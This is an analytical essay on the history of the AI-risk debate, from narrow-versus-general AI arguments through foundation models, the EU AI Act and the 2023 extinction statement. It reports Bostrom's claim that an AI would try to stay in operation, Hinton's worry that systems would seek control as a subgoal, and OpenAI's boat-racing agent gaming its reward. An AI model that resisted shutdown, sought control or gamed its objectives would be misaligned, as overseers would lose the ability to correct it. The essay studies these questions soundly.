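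They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors were violent primates, and cleverness helped them gain rank and reproduce. Among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but nobody breeds AI systems that way, so they need not have one. A machine's intelligence would serve whatever goals people gave it.

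This argument applies to general AI as well as narrow AI. LeCun and Zador allow for "armies of superintelligent robots" and expect even those to remain under human command. If they are right, general AI will not try to take over, no matter when it arrives. Pinker had made the same argument about evolution, and Etzioni had made a similar point about autonomy in 2014.

LeCun and Zador's argument works well against the *Terminator* films, but less well against Bostrom, who also thought that intelligence could serve any goal. Bostrom claimed that a machine would try to stay in operation whatever its goal, even without a survival instinct, and LeCun and Zador do not discuss this claim. They also assume that people give machines the goals they meant to give. Metz describes a system that OpenAI trained to win points in a boat-racing video game, which it did by spinning in circles, hitting stone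 walls and ramming other boats. It had no wish to dominate anyone, and it was about as narrow as a system can be. The example shows how a goal can go wrong, but not that the result would be catastrophic, because nothing was at stake in the game.

LeCun and Zador also acknowledged that catastrophe was possible. They wrote that, at worst, people might use AI to fight a third world war, and would have only themselves to blame.

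### Pesenti and Musk

Jérôme Pesenti was better qualified to judge AI systems than Musk, Zuckerberg or Pinker. He had worked on Watson at IBM and on medical AI at another company before he took charge of AI at Facebook in 2018. On 13 May 2020 he responded on Twitter to a CNBC article about Musk's poor reputation among AI researchers. The Independent's *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* quotes him as writing that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about when he talks about ..." and that there was "no such thing as AGI". He also wrote that nobody was close to matching human intelligence.

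Musk replied the next day with only "Facebook sucks". Pesenti said that what he had written was his personal opinion. In a further tweet, which TNW's *Facebook's head of AI thinks Elon Musk has no idea* (2020) reproduces, Pesenti called AGI "a meaningless concept" and said that Musk talked about machines taking over instead of real issues such as fairness.

"There is no such thing as AGI" could mean that nobody has built it, that nobody can build it, or that the term has no clear meaning. Musk would have agreed that nobody had built it. Pesenti mainly meant that the term was unclear, as he explained soon afterwards in *Facebook as an AI company*, an interview with Turck. He said that human intelligence is not general because it is specialised for surviving on this planet. People also used "AGI" to suggest that a machine as intelligent as a person would go on to improve itself without limit,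 which does not follow.

Both points are reasonable, but they do not remove the danger. Pesenti's tweet refers to "matching human intelligence", so he evidently thought that phrase had a meaning. In those terms, Musk's warning is that a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence might escape human control. Pesenti's remaining answer is that such machines were far away. He told Turck that they would not arrive within a decade and that he did not know how long they would take.

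Pesenti's record on shorter forecasts was mixed. In December 2019 he told Knight (2019), in an interview for Wired, that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold a year and had reached seven figures, but would not reach nine because "nobody can afford that". OpenAI's chief executive later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In the interview with Turck, Pesenti admitted that he and many other experts were surprised by how much systems still gained from scale. He was proud of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that could talk for half an hour about subjects such as ancient Greek philosophy and tea without being programmed with rules about either, but he said it lacked common sense and memory. BlenderBot, which Pesenti knew far better than Musk did, was still much less narrow than AlphaGo.

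### What companies told different audiences

Gieryn found that John Tyndall described science as practical or theoretical depending on whom he was arguing with. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would have called AI broad when they wanted recruits or money, and narrow when someone warned of a catastrophe. The comparison is rough because recruits and investors read the same newspapers as the worried public.

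Facebook partly fits the prediction. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, reports that LeCun set up the company's research laboratory with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. When people asked about dangerous robots in 2017, LeCun stressed how far away general AI was, and by 2020 Pesenti was saying there was no such thing. But Pesenti gave both descriptions to the same audience, telling Knight in a single answer that the laboratory's objective was "to match human intelligence" and that the concept of AGI did not mean much. He was equally cautious when Turck, a venture capitalist, interviewed him at a technology industry event, where a grander description might have impressed investors.

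Inside Facebook, the narrow description of AI justified spending money on research. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company had been reluctant to pay for research with no product attached, and that he still judged the laboratory by its effect on products. Pesenti listed the laboratory's contributions to image recognition, translation and the removal of hate speech. This is consistent with Gieryn's theory, since speakers choose the description their funders want to hear. But then nobody can predict which description a company will use without knowing who is paying and what for.

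OpenAI and DeepMind are clearer counterexamples. Both named general AI as their goal, and OpenAI did so while taking on Microsoft as a partner in 2019. Neither dismissed the warnings by saying that AI was narrow. In their 2016 submissions to the White House, OpenAI supported public research on long-term safety, and DeepMind admitted that AlphaGo was narrow but called its methods general. In 2018 Hassabis told Metz that Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme. He said the threat had not arrived, and that people should prepare "when things are calm" for more serious problems in later decades. Like Etzioni, he accepted that existing AI was limited, but he drew the opposite conclusion. A company openly trying to build general AI can hardly call it meaningless, so its interests may have ruled out Pesenti's answer, but they did not require Hassabis to say that the danger was real.

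Musk fits Gieryn's account as well as any of the sceptics. A few weeks after he told Zuckerberg's dinner guests that AI was dangerous, he phoned LeCun for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In 2018, after two fatal crashes involving Tesla's driving software, he made almost the same argument Zuckerberg had used against him, complaining to investors on an earnings call that journalists ignored the deaths the technology could prevent.

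## From 2016: Critics who put the present harms of narrow AI first

In June 2016, a year before Musk, Zuckerberg and Pinker began arguing about machines that nobody had built, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, complained about how much attention such machines were getting. In her New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that the warnings of Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples came from narrow systems, such as software that American courts used to assess offenders. Journalists had reported that this software was biased against Black defendants.

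In a closing passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford also wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced discrimination, she argued, had more immediate threats. People's circumstances affect which dangers they notice, so a small group of similar people will probably overlook some. But the dangers they do notice may still be real, and a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten poor people as well as rich ones.

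Etzioni and Ng agreed with Crawford that existing AI was narrow and that superintelligence was getting too much attention. But they used the limits of narrow systems to reassure the public, while Crawford thought those systems were already hurting people. Alan Bundy's later warning about machines too dumb for their jobs was closer to her view, though he worried mainly about accidents and she about injustice.

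In October 2016, just after the White House published its report on AI, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Crawford had also written a report on AI's social and economic effects with Meredith Whittaker and others, and submitted it to the White House science office. Crawford and Whittaker later founded the AI Now Institute, which studies those effects.

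Critics who make the distraction argument usually add that there is better evidence for present harms, and that talk of general AI serves the companies that sell AI. These three claims are independent. Weak evidence for a danger doesn't mean that warnings about it distract anyone, and a warning can be true even if it makes money for a company. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) similarly recommend separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk.

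### The evidence for present harms

Investigators can examine a court's software and count its errors, but they can't do this with a superintelligence. In Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, from June 2023, Whittaker says there is no more evidence that AI will pose existential risks than there was in 1950, and adds that "ghost stories are contagious". She was exaggerating, because researchers had by then watched simple systems, such as OpenAI's boat-racing program, pursue badly chosen goals. That evidence falls far short of showing that extinction is likely.

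Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for better evidence in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold and often unsubstantiated claims, and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Several papers tied the loss of control to machine consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Muehlhauser and Soares had been saying for years that consciousness had nothing to do with the danger. But Bareis and colleagues reviewed only articles in two academic databases, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so their findings are a fair criticism of the journal literature but not of Bostrom's book.

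Better evidence for present harms also does not settle which danger deserves more attention. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies with the basic principle of risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths.

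In their 2023 Noema essay, three academics in Montreal and the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because disbelief risks an infinite loss, and any chance of such a loss, however small, outweighs everything else. The comparison is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but the calculation above contains no infinite quantity. The disagreement is about the probability of extinction, which the four call extremely low without giving a figure.

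The essay also points out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is unlikely. Russell had used an asteroid to argue for the opposite conclusion, but he imagined one that astronomers already knew would hit. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an unexpected strike from craters and telescope surveys. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so there is less reason to be confident that the risk is low.

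### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its citations included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the ethical problems of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter within days.

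The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* said that AI's harms were "real and present" and followed from the acts of people and corporations. PC Gamer reported that the harms it listed included the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The statement called for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, and warned that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasised utopia or apocalypse. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

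The statement asserts that the distraction happens, and the Noema essay explains how it might. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also pay attention to what others are paying attention to, so a frightening topic can take over a public debate. The essay concludes that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, but not the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with its premise that attention is finite, since an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. The essay answers that people could still intervene at natural checkpoints on the way to a dangerous superintelligence, such as the automation of mines and chip factories. Someone who expects the danger to come through software alone, with little warning, has no reason to accept that answer.

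The best test of crowding out was done on members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how many points the existential headlines moved the ratings on each scale, and whether each effect was statistically significant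 after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment (3,000 people) | June experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
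| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May), not significant | +0.11, not significant |

If the distraction argument were true of individual readers, the existential headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harm. The only negative figure in the table is from May, when people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, and that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few such results were likely by chance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce this one. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

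*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post adds that Hoes can hardly have been biased in favour of this finding, since she called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

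Her caution is justified, because the experiments leave out much of what Crawford and the Noema essay describe. The control group read no headlines, but in a real newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased software without readers knowing. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislator or funder has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

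Other research gives little sign that fear of extinction dominates concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concerns were not dominant. The five-year limit probably reduced the number who chose more distant dangers.

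There is much less evidence about institutions. Bareis and colleagues list signs that the warnings reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who shares the concern, later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, a group that campaigns on extinction risk helped draft a bill requiring safety tests for the most advanced models.

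These examples show that the warnings gained attention, but not that other problems received less. California's governor vetoed the bill, and in 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which has detailed rules for narrow systems used in hiring, credit and policing.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), says it takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that the movements most concerned with them receive "outsized resources". The Musk Foundation, for example, gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021. But such a gift takes money from research on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded it, and Musk had shown little interest in doing so. Public research councils are more likely to face a trade-off, since they divide a fixed budget. To test the claim, someone would have to compare their grants, or the time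 legislatures spent on each subject, before and after the warnings of 2023.

### Who gains from talk of general AI

Fortune (2023) quotes Bender, a computational linguist, as accusing the pause letter of "unhinged A.I. hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, so a warning about it can also advertise it. The extinction statement that followed in May strengthened the suspicion of commercial motives because, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

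The AI Now Institute developed the point in 2025, calling AGI a mythology and "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate harms of data centres because he thought AI had the best chance of solving climate change. Companies can justify almost any present harm in this way if they never have to say how or when the benefit will arrive. AI Now also reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which supports its view that companies use the term for commercial purposes.

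AI Now argues that warnings of extinction have much the same effect as promises of abundance. Both present AI as enormously powerful, and both encourage the idea that the United States must win a race against China. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, and AI Now is right that a warning can help the industry it is meant to restrain. But AI Now gives no estimate of how much investment the warnings attracted, and the companies would surely have promoted their products without them.

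Executives also disagreed about the warnings. In Heaven's article, Yann LeCun of Meta (formerly Facebook) describes them as "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, calls them "an absurd use of our time". Both men would have had a commercial reason to repeat the warnings if talk of extinction helped every company sell AI, so the companies' interests probably differed. Meta gave away its language models for others to build on, so it had much to lose from restrictions on open release. Companies could profit from dismissing the danger as well as from announcing it, so commercial interest is a poor guide to whether the danger is real.

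AI Now also thinks that the mythology of AGI hides the shallowness of existing models, but "shallow" is no longer a good description of them. AI Now complained that companies measured progress with tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which it said captured only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. A high score on closed questions doesn't show that AI can cure cancer, but by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd, models were scoring 94 per cent on FrontierMath.

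### A different contest over expertise

These critics also had trouble getting recognition as experts. Gebru was co-head of AI ethics at Google when she worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper, which contributed to her firing, according to Fortune (2023). She had the technical background that sceptics said Musk and Hawking lacked, but it did not protect her when she criticised a product her employer wanted to build. Two years later the pause letter cited the paper as an authority, but the objections that Gebru and her co-authors raised to the letter received much less attention than the letter itself.

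AI Now wants a wider definition of expertise. Nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools, but the institute says they are often given only a token role. It argues that talk of AGI makes this worse because people with technical skills are then treated as authorities on every field the technology might change. As an example, it cites the claim, published in Nature, that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work.

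Collins and Evans would recognise the nurses' claim, because it resembles the one they accepted from Cumbrian sheep farmers. A nurse who sees a program raise false alarms every night knows something about it that its designers may not. But this is contributory expertise in nursing, and it helps no more than Ng's experience of building AI does in judging what machines will be able to do in thirty years.

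The critics were also sometimes quick to exclude others. The German writer Jürgen Geuter said that the people behind the pause letter had read "way too much science fiction" and too little about political economy. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had likewise attributed the worry to science-fiction authors. The panel wanted to defend AI research and Geuter wanted to draw attention to the companies' power, but in these remarks neither explained what was wrong with the argument.

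Some in industry adopted the critics' language. When Jérôme Pesenti of Facebook dismissed AGI in 2020, he complained that Musk was ignoring real issues such as fairness. An executive could use the distraction argument to deflect a question about superintelligence without conceding anything about his own products. Crawford and "Stochastic Parrots" both called for scrutiny of those products.

### Attempts to replace the division

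Several researchers thought both camps were drawing the line in the wrong place. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides presentists and futurists. He traces the futurists' view partly to the principle that all human lives count equally, including future ones. He observes that the same principle leads people to oppose racial bias but leads some futurists to neglect such bias in favour of dangers that might affect many more people.

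Baum proposes to divide the field instead between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. He rewrites the opening of Crawford's article so that the distraction is no longer the fear of superintelligence but the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph. In his version, the millions of dollars and the conferences go to the science of AI, and discrimination and existential risk both appear as problems that deserve attention. This is generous to both camps, but it avoids Crawford's complaint that one danger was getting attention at the expense of others, even though societalists with limited funds would still have to choose between them.

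In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that policies and collaborations developed for present problems could shape what happens much later, so people who worry about the distant future should help to get them right. People who work on immediate problems could in turn use the others' forecasting and contingency planning.

The most useful proposal is to stop treating the division as a single question. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

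- Capabilities: whether the concern is about current systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects come soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: how well anyone understands the problem.
- Extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each question is a matter of degree, and the same system can count as near-term on one and long-term on another. A sentencing program is current technology, but if it entrenches inequality, its effects could last for generations. The usual labels make it a near-term problem, so the lasting damage tends to go unstudied. Prunkl and Whittlestone class AI Now's work as research on the immediate effects of current systems, and say that the longer-term effects of such systems have received too little study.

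Their scheme also shows that the distinction between narrow and general AI can settle little. The word "narrow" describes a system's capabilities, not how long its effects will last or how bad they could be. Crawford's strongest point concerned how certain a harm is, and Bostrom's concerned how extreme it could be, so both could be right. Their remaining disagreement is partly about values, such as whether to help the worst-off people alive today before people who do not yet exist.

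### Whether one remedy can serve both

The camps could postpone that question if the same measures reduced both kinds of risk. Baum's best example is technical research. Both presentists and futurists praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm, and its lead author, Dario Amodei, thought the distinction between near and long term was unnecessary for such work. *Bridging the gap* applies the same idea to policy, borrowing the legal notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. One person might want independent audits of AI companies because of discrimination, and another because of the risk of losing control. In 2023 a working group that included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, took a similar position. According to VentureBeat, Nelson wrote that both present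 harms and uncertain future hazards deserved urgent attention.

The Noema essay accepts that some rules would serve both purposes, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, but it doubts that many would. Its best example is the open release of AI models. Someone who fears a system beyond human control may want to forbid companies from publishing their models, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. But people who worry about monopoly and hidden bias may want the models published, so that outsiders can inspect them and competitors can build on them. An audit can't resolve that conflict, so a government has to decide which danger it takes more seriously.

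More often the remedies are different. The California bill would have required safety tests for the most advanced models, but a court can discriminate with a program far too small for the bill to cover. A single agency could enforce rules for both kinds of program, but it would need statisticians to check the court's program for bias and security specialists to test whether an advanced model could evade its operators' control, and it would have to pay both from one budget.

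## 2020 to 2026: General-purpose models and what became of the argument

In 2016 Kate Crawford's example of AI, a program that assessed offenders for American courts, was clearly different from Nick Bostrom's superintelligence. Within a few years companies were selling systems that fitted neither description. A customer could ask the same system to summarise a judgment, write a computer program and translate a letter into Polish, although nobody had built it specifically for any of those tasks.

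### One model, many tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in May 2020, only to predict how a piece of text continues. Text records people doing many different things, so a system that predicts it well has to pick up some of what they know, even though the task sounds as narrow as playing Go. For example, knowing geography helps it predict the word after "the capital of Peru is", and being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network), more than 100 times as many as OpenAI's previous model.

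Earlier language models had needed extra training for each new task, usually on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could perform many tasks without it. The model was given an instruction in ordinary English, sometimes with one or more worked examples, and continued the text with its parameters unchanged. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3 per cent right from the instruction alone, 68.0 per cent after one example and 71.2 per cent after several. The last score equalled or exceeded that of every system trained specially for the test that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words, and use an invented word correctly after reading one definition.

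GPT-3 was also bad at some things, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that it beat specially trained models on some tests and lost to them on others. Brown and colleagues left open whether it learned a new task from the examples or recognised one from its training. A sceptic could therefore call it a narrow text predictor with a huge memory. But when Alan Bundy called Watson narrow in 2017, he meant that IBM had to make another version for each new job. A GPT-3 user only had to type a different request.

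In 2021, more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, named such systems "foundation models". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The researchers considered the term "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid how unfinished the models were. They reported that almost all the best language systems were by then adaptations of a few such models, and that transfer learning, in which a system applies to one task what it learned from another, had made this possible. Language research had thus seen, within five years, both developments that the White House council named in 2016 as signs that general AI might be approaching: one method replacing many, and progress on transfer learning.

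Bommasani and colleagues thought that the models of 2021 might be far from posing catastrophic risks, but that their generality was a reason to reconsider questions the field had treated as marginal. Nobody could list everything such a model could do. AlphaGo could not drive because it was designed only to play Go, but when GPT-3 failed at a task, it might only mean that the user had phrased the request badly. For instance, GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers.

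DeepMind extended the method beyond text in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network trained to predict what came next in a stream of numbers representing words, pieces of images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints. With the same parameters, Gato could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had to learn each game separately. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the expert it had learned from.

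Gato is a better answer to Bundy than GPT-3, because it could act as well as write, and it had no "Big Switch" to send each task to a separate program. But it was a mediocre generalist. It learned by copying recordings of specialised systems, and most of them still beat it. It matched or exceeded the average person at 23 Atari games, while a similar network trained only on Atari did so at 44. It was also much less adaptable than GPT-3, since seeing a demonstration of an unfamiliar task hardly helped it. Kevin Kelly had argued in 2017 that a general-purpose mind would always lose to specialists, and for a network of Gato's size he was right. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network would close much of the gap, but they had kept Gato to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

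### A category in law

When European legislators finished the AI Act in 2024, they called these systems "general-purpose" models, a term the Stanford group had rejected. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and its developers trained it on a large amount of unlabelled data.

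The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which the European Commission estimated would cost tens of millions of euros. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that. Since August 2025, companies that sell models with systemic risk in Europe have had to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's text mentions chemical and biological weapons among those risks, along with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

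In 2019 the Commission's expert group discussed general AI only in a footnote because its members could not agree about it. The Act avoids that disagreement. A model can be general-purpose in law without equalling a person at anything, so a regulator can ask whether a company might lose control of it without first deciding whether it is a general AI. Legislators no longer needed general AI to exist before they made rules about control. Their decision to regulate doesn't show that the danger is real, since they also regulate things that turn out to be harmless.

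### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023, Bengio and Hinton changed their minds about the risk of catastrophe from AI.

Bengio knew about the warnings. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and following its argument. He still thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anyone. He expected human-level AI to work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He was glad that other people studied the subject, and carried on with his own work.

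Bengio had believed almost all of the argument from narrowness. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how seldom it failed, and concluded that the best systems had essentially mastered language. GPT-4 then showed obvious progress in deliberate reasoning. Bengio and others had published arguments that neural networks lacked an ingredient needed for such reasoning, yet OpenAI had probably added little except more computing power and better data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

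Bengio had granted the rest of Russell's case in 2019, so when he changed his premise about timing, his conclusion changed too. His estimate fell from centuries to as little as five years on a few months' evidence, which suggests that the first estimate had little support, and the second may not have much more. The new range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can check it yet. But his worry doesn't depend on the exact year. When he began to read about AI safety, he decided that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", and that would matter even if he had twenty years.

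Hinton gave a different reason. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age. Fortune (2023) reports that he told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views". He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than brains, but now thought that they might have a better way of learning. Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports a talk in which he explained that copies of a model can run on different machines and share whatever any one of them learns. People have to teach one another slowly. Bengio, who found this persuasive, puts human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading out the parameters of even a small model like Gato, at 16 bits each, would take more than fifteen years, while one computer can send them to another in seconds or minutes.

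This argument is about what digital machines could become, so the reply that existing AI is narrow does not answer it. The argument shows only that such machines might come to know far more than people, not that they would be dangerous. To argue that they would be, Hinton relied on something close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence. He expected that someone would eventually let these systems set their own intermediate goals, and that a system would soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". Oren Etzioni had said in 2014 that intelligence is not the same as autonomy. Hinton agreed that machines have no inborn drives, but feared that people would give them autonomy because it was useful.

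### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement with Hinton and Bengio at the head of the signatories. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Heaven that the center chose "extinction" over "existential risk" because people interpret the second phrase in many different ways.

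In 2016 the committee of the main AI society had attributed such fears to prominent people from other disciplines. After the new list, critics could no longer say that the people who worried did not know how AI worked. It included both people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, two of the three who wrote the one on deep learning, and one of the two who wrote the one on reinforcement learning. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, also signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did.

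The list is weaker evidence of what the signatories believed. The sentence they signed contains no date, no probability and no account of how extinction would happen, so a researcher who put the chance at one per cent this century could sign it alongside one who expected disaster within ten years. A campaign that collects eminent names cannot show how common their opinion is, although the press release calls the signatories a "historic coalition". Scott Alexander's 2015 list had the same limitation. A survey by AI Impacts later in 2023 found a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction, the same as in 2016.

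Public attention changed much more than that median did. Asterisk's *Why Worry?*, an introduction to a magazine issue on AI, recalls that in January 2023 its editors expected to have to persuade anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". By June Britain's prime minister was calling AI an existential risk. In September 2026 a warning by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days, whereas a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Fortune (2026) concludes that the reach was new but the argument was not obviously new. The wording had barely changed, but the evidence had, because by 2026 the systems Leike had been worrying about could do far more.

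### LeCun and the claim that current methods will stall

LeCun, who had called the warnings preposterous, still rejected them. In May 2024 he replied to Leike that somebody needed the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently worked out how to control machines smarter than people. He had earlier argued that AI did only one job at a time. Now he argued that language models were the wrong kind of system, because they learn from text and so never acquire a cat's grasp of how objects move or the ability to plan what to do about them. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company to build systems that would learn this from video and other sensory data.

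LeCun had illustrated this technical claim with an example in a January 2022 interview. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. Either some text did explain it or the models had worked it out from related facts. LeCun can fairly reply that answering one question about a table doesn't show an understanding of the physical world, and robots that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen are still much rarer than programs that can pass examinations.

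Many researchers shared a milder form of his doubt. In AAAI's 2025 survey, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. But developers keep changing their methods. They have added to text prediction by, for example, training models on images and rewarding them for solving problems. The respondents' doubt is therefore not reassuring, because they could be right that scaling alone will fail and a laboratory could still reach general AI with one further idea.

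### General intelligence as an incoherent idea

A second group of critics attacked the concept of general AI instead of arguing about how far away it was. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech's school of public policy, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, that general intelligence is not a coherent basis for policy. His subtitle calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". An essay in Tech Policy Press calls AGI "a thought exercise rather than a practical research agenda" and says it draws researchers and officials away from better-defined goals. Its author had contributed to a paper that lists six ways treating AGI as the field's main goal does harm.

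Steven Pinker and Jérôme Pesenti had said much the same about the concept years earlier, with some justification. Companies and researchers use "AGI" for so many things that a law that depended on the word would be easy to dispute in court. But the AAAI survey is weak evidence for the argument in the Tech Policy Press essay. Most respondents ranked an acceptable balance of risk and benefit above pursuing AGI directly, and they may well have done so because they think AGI is possible and dangerous.

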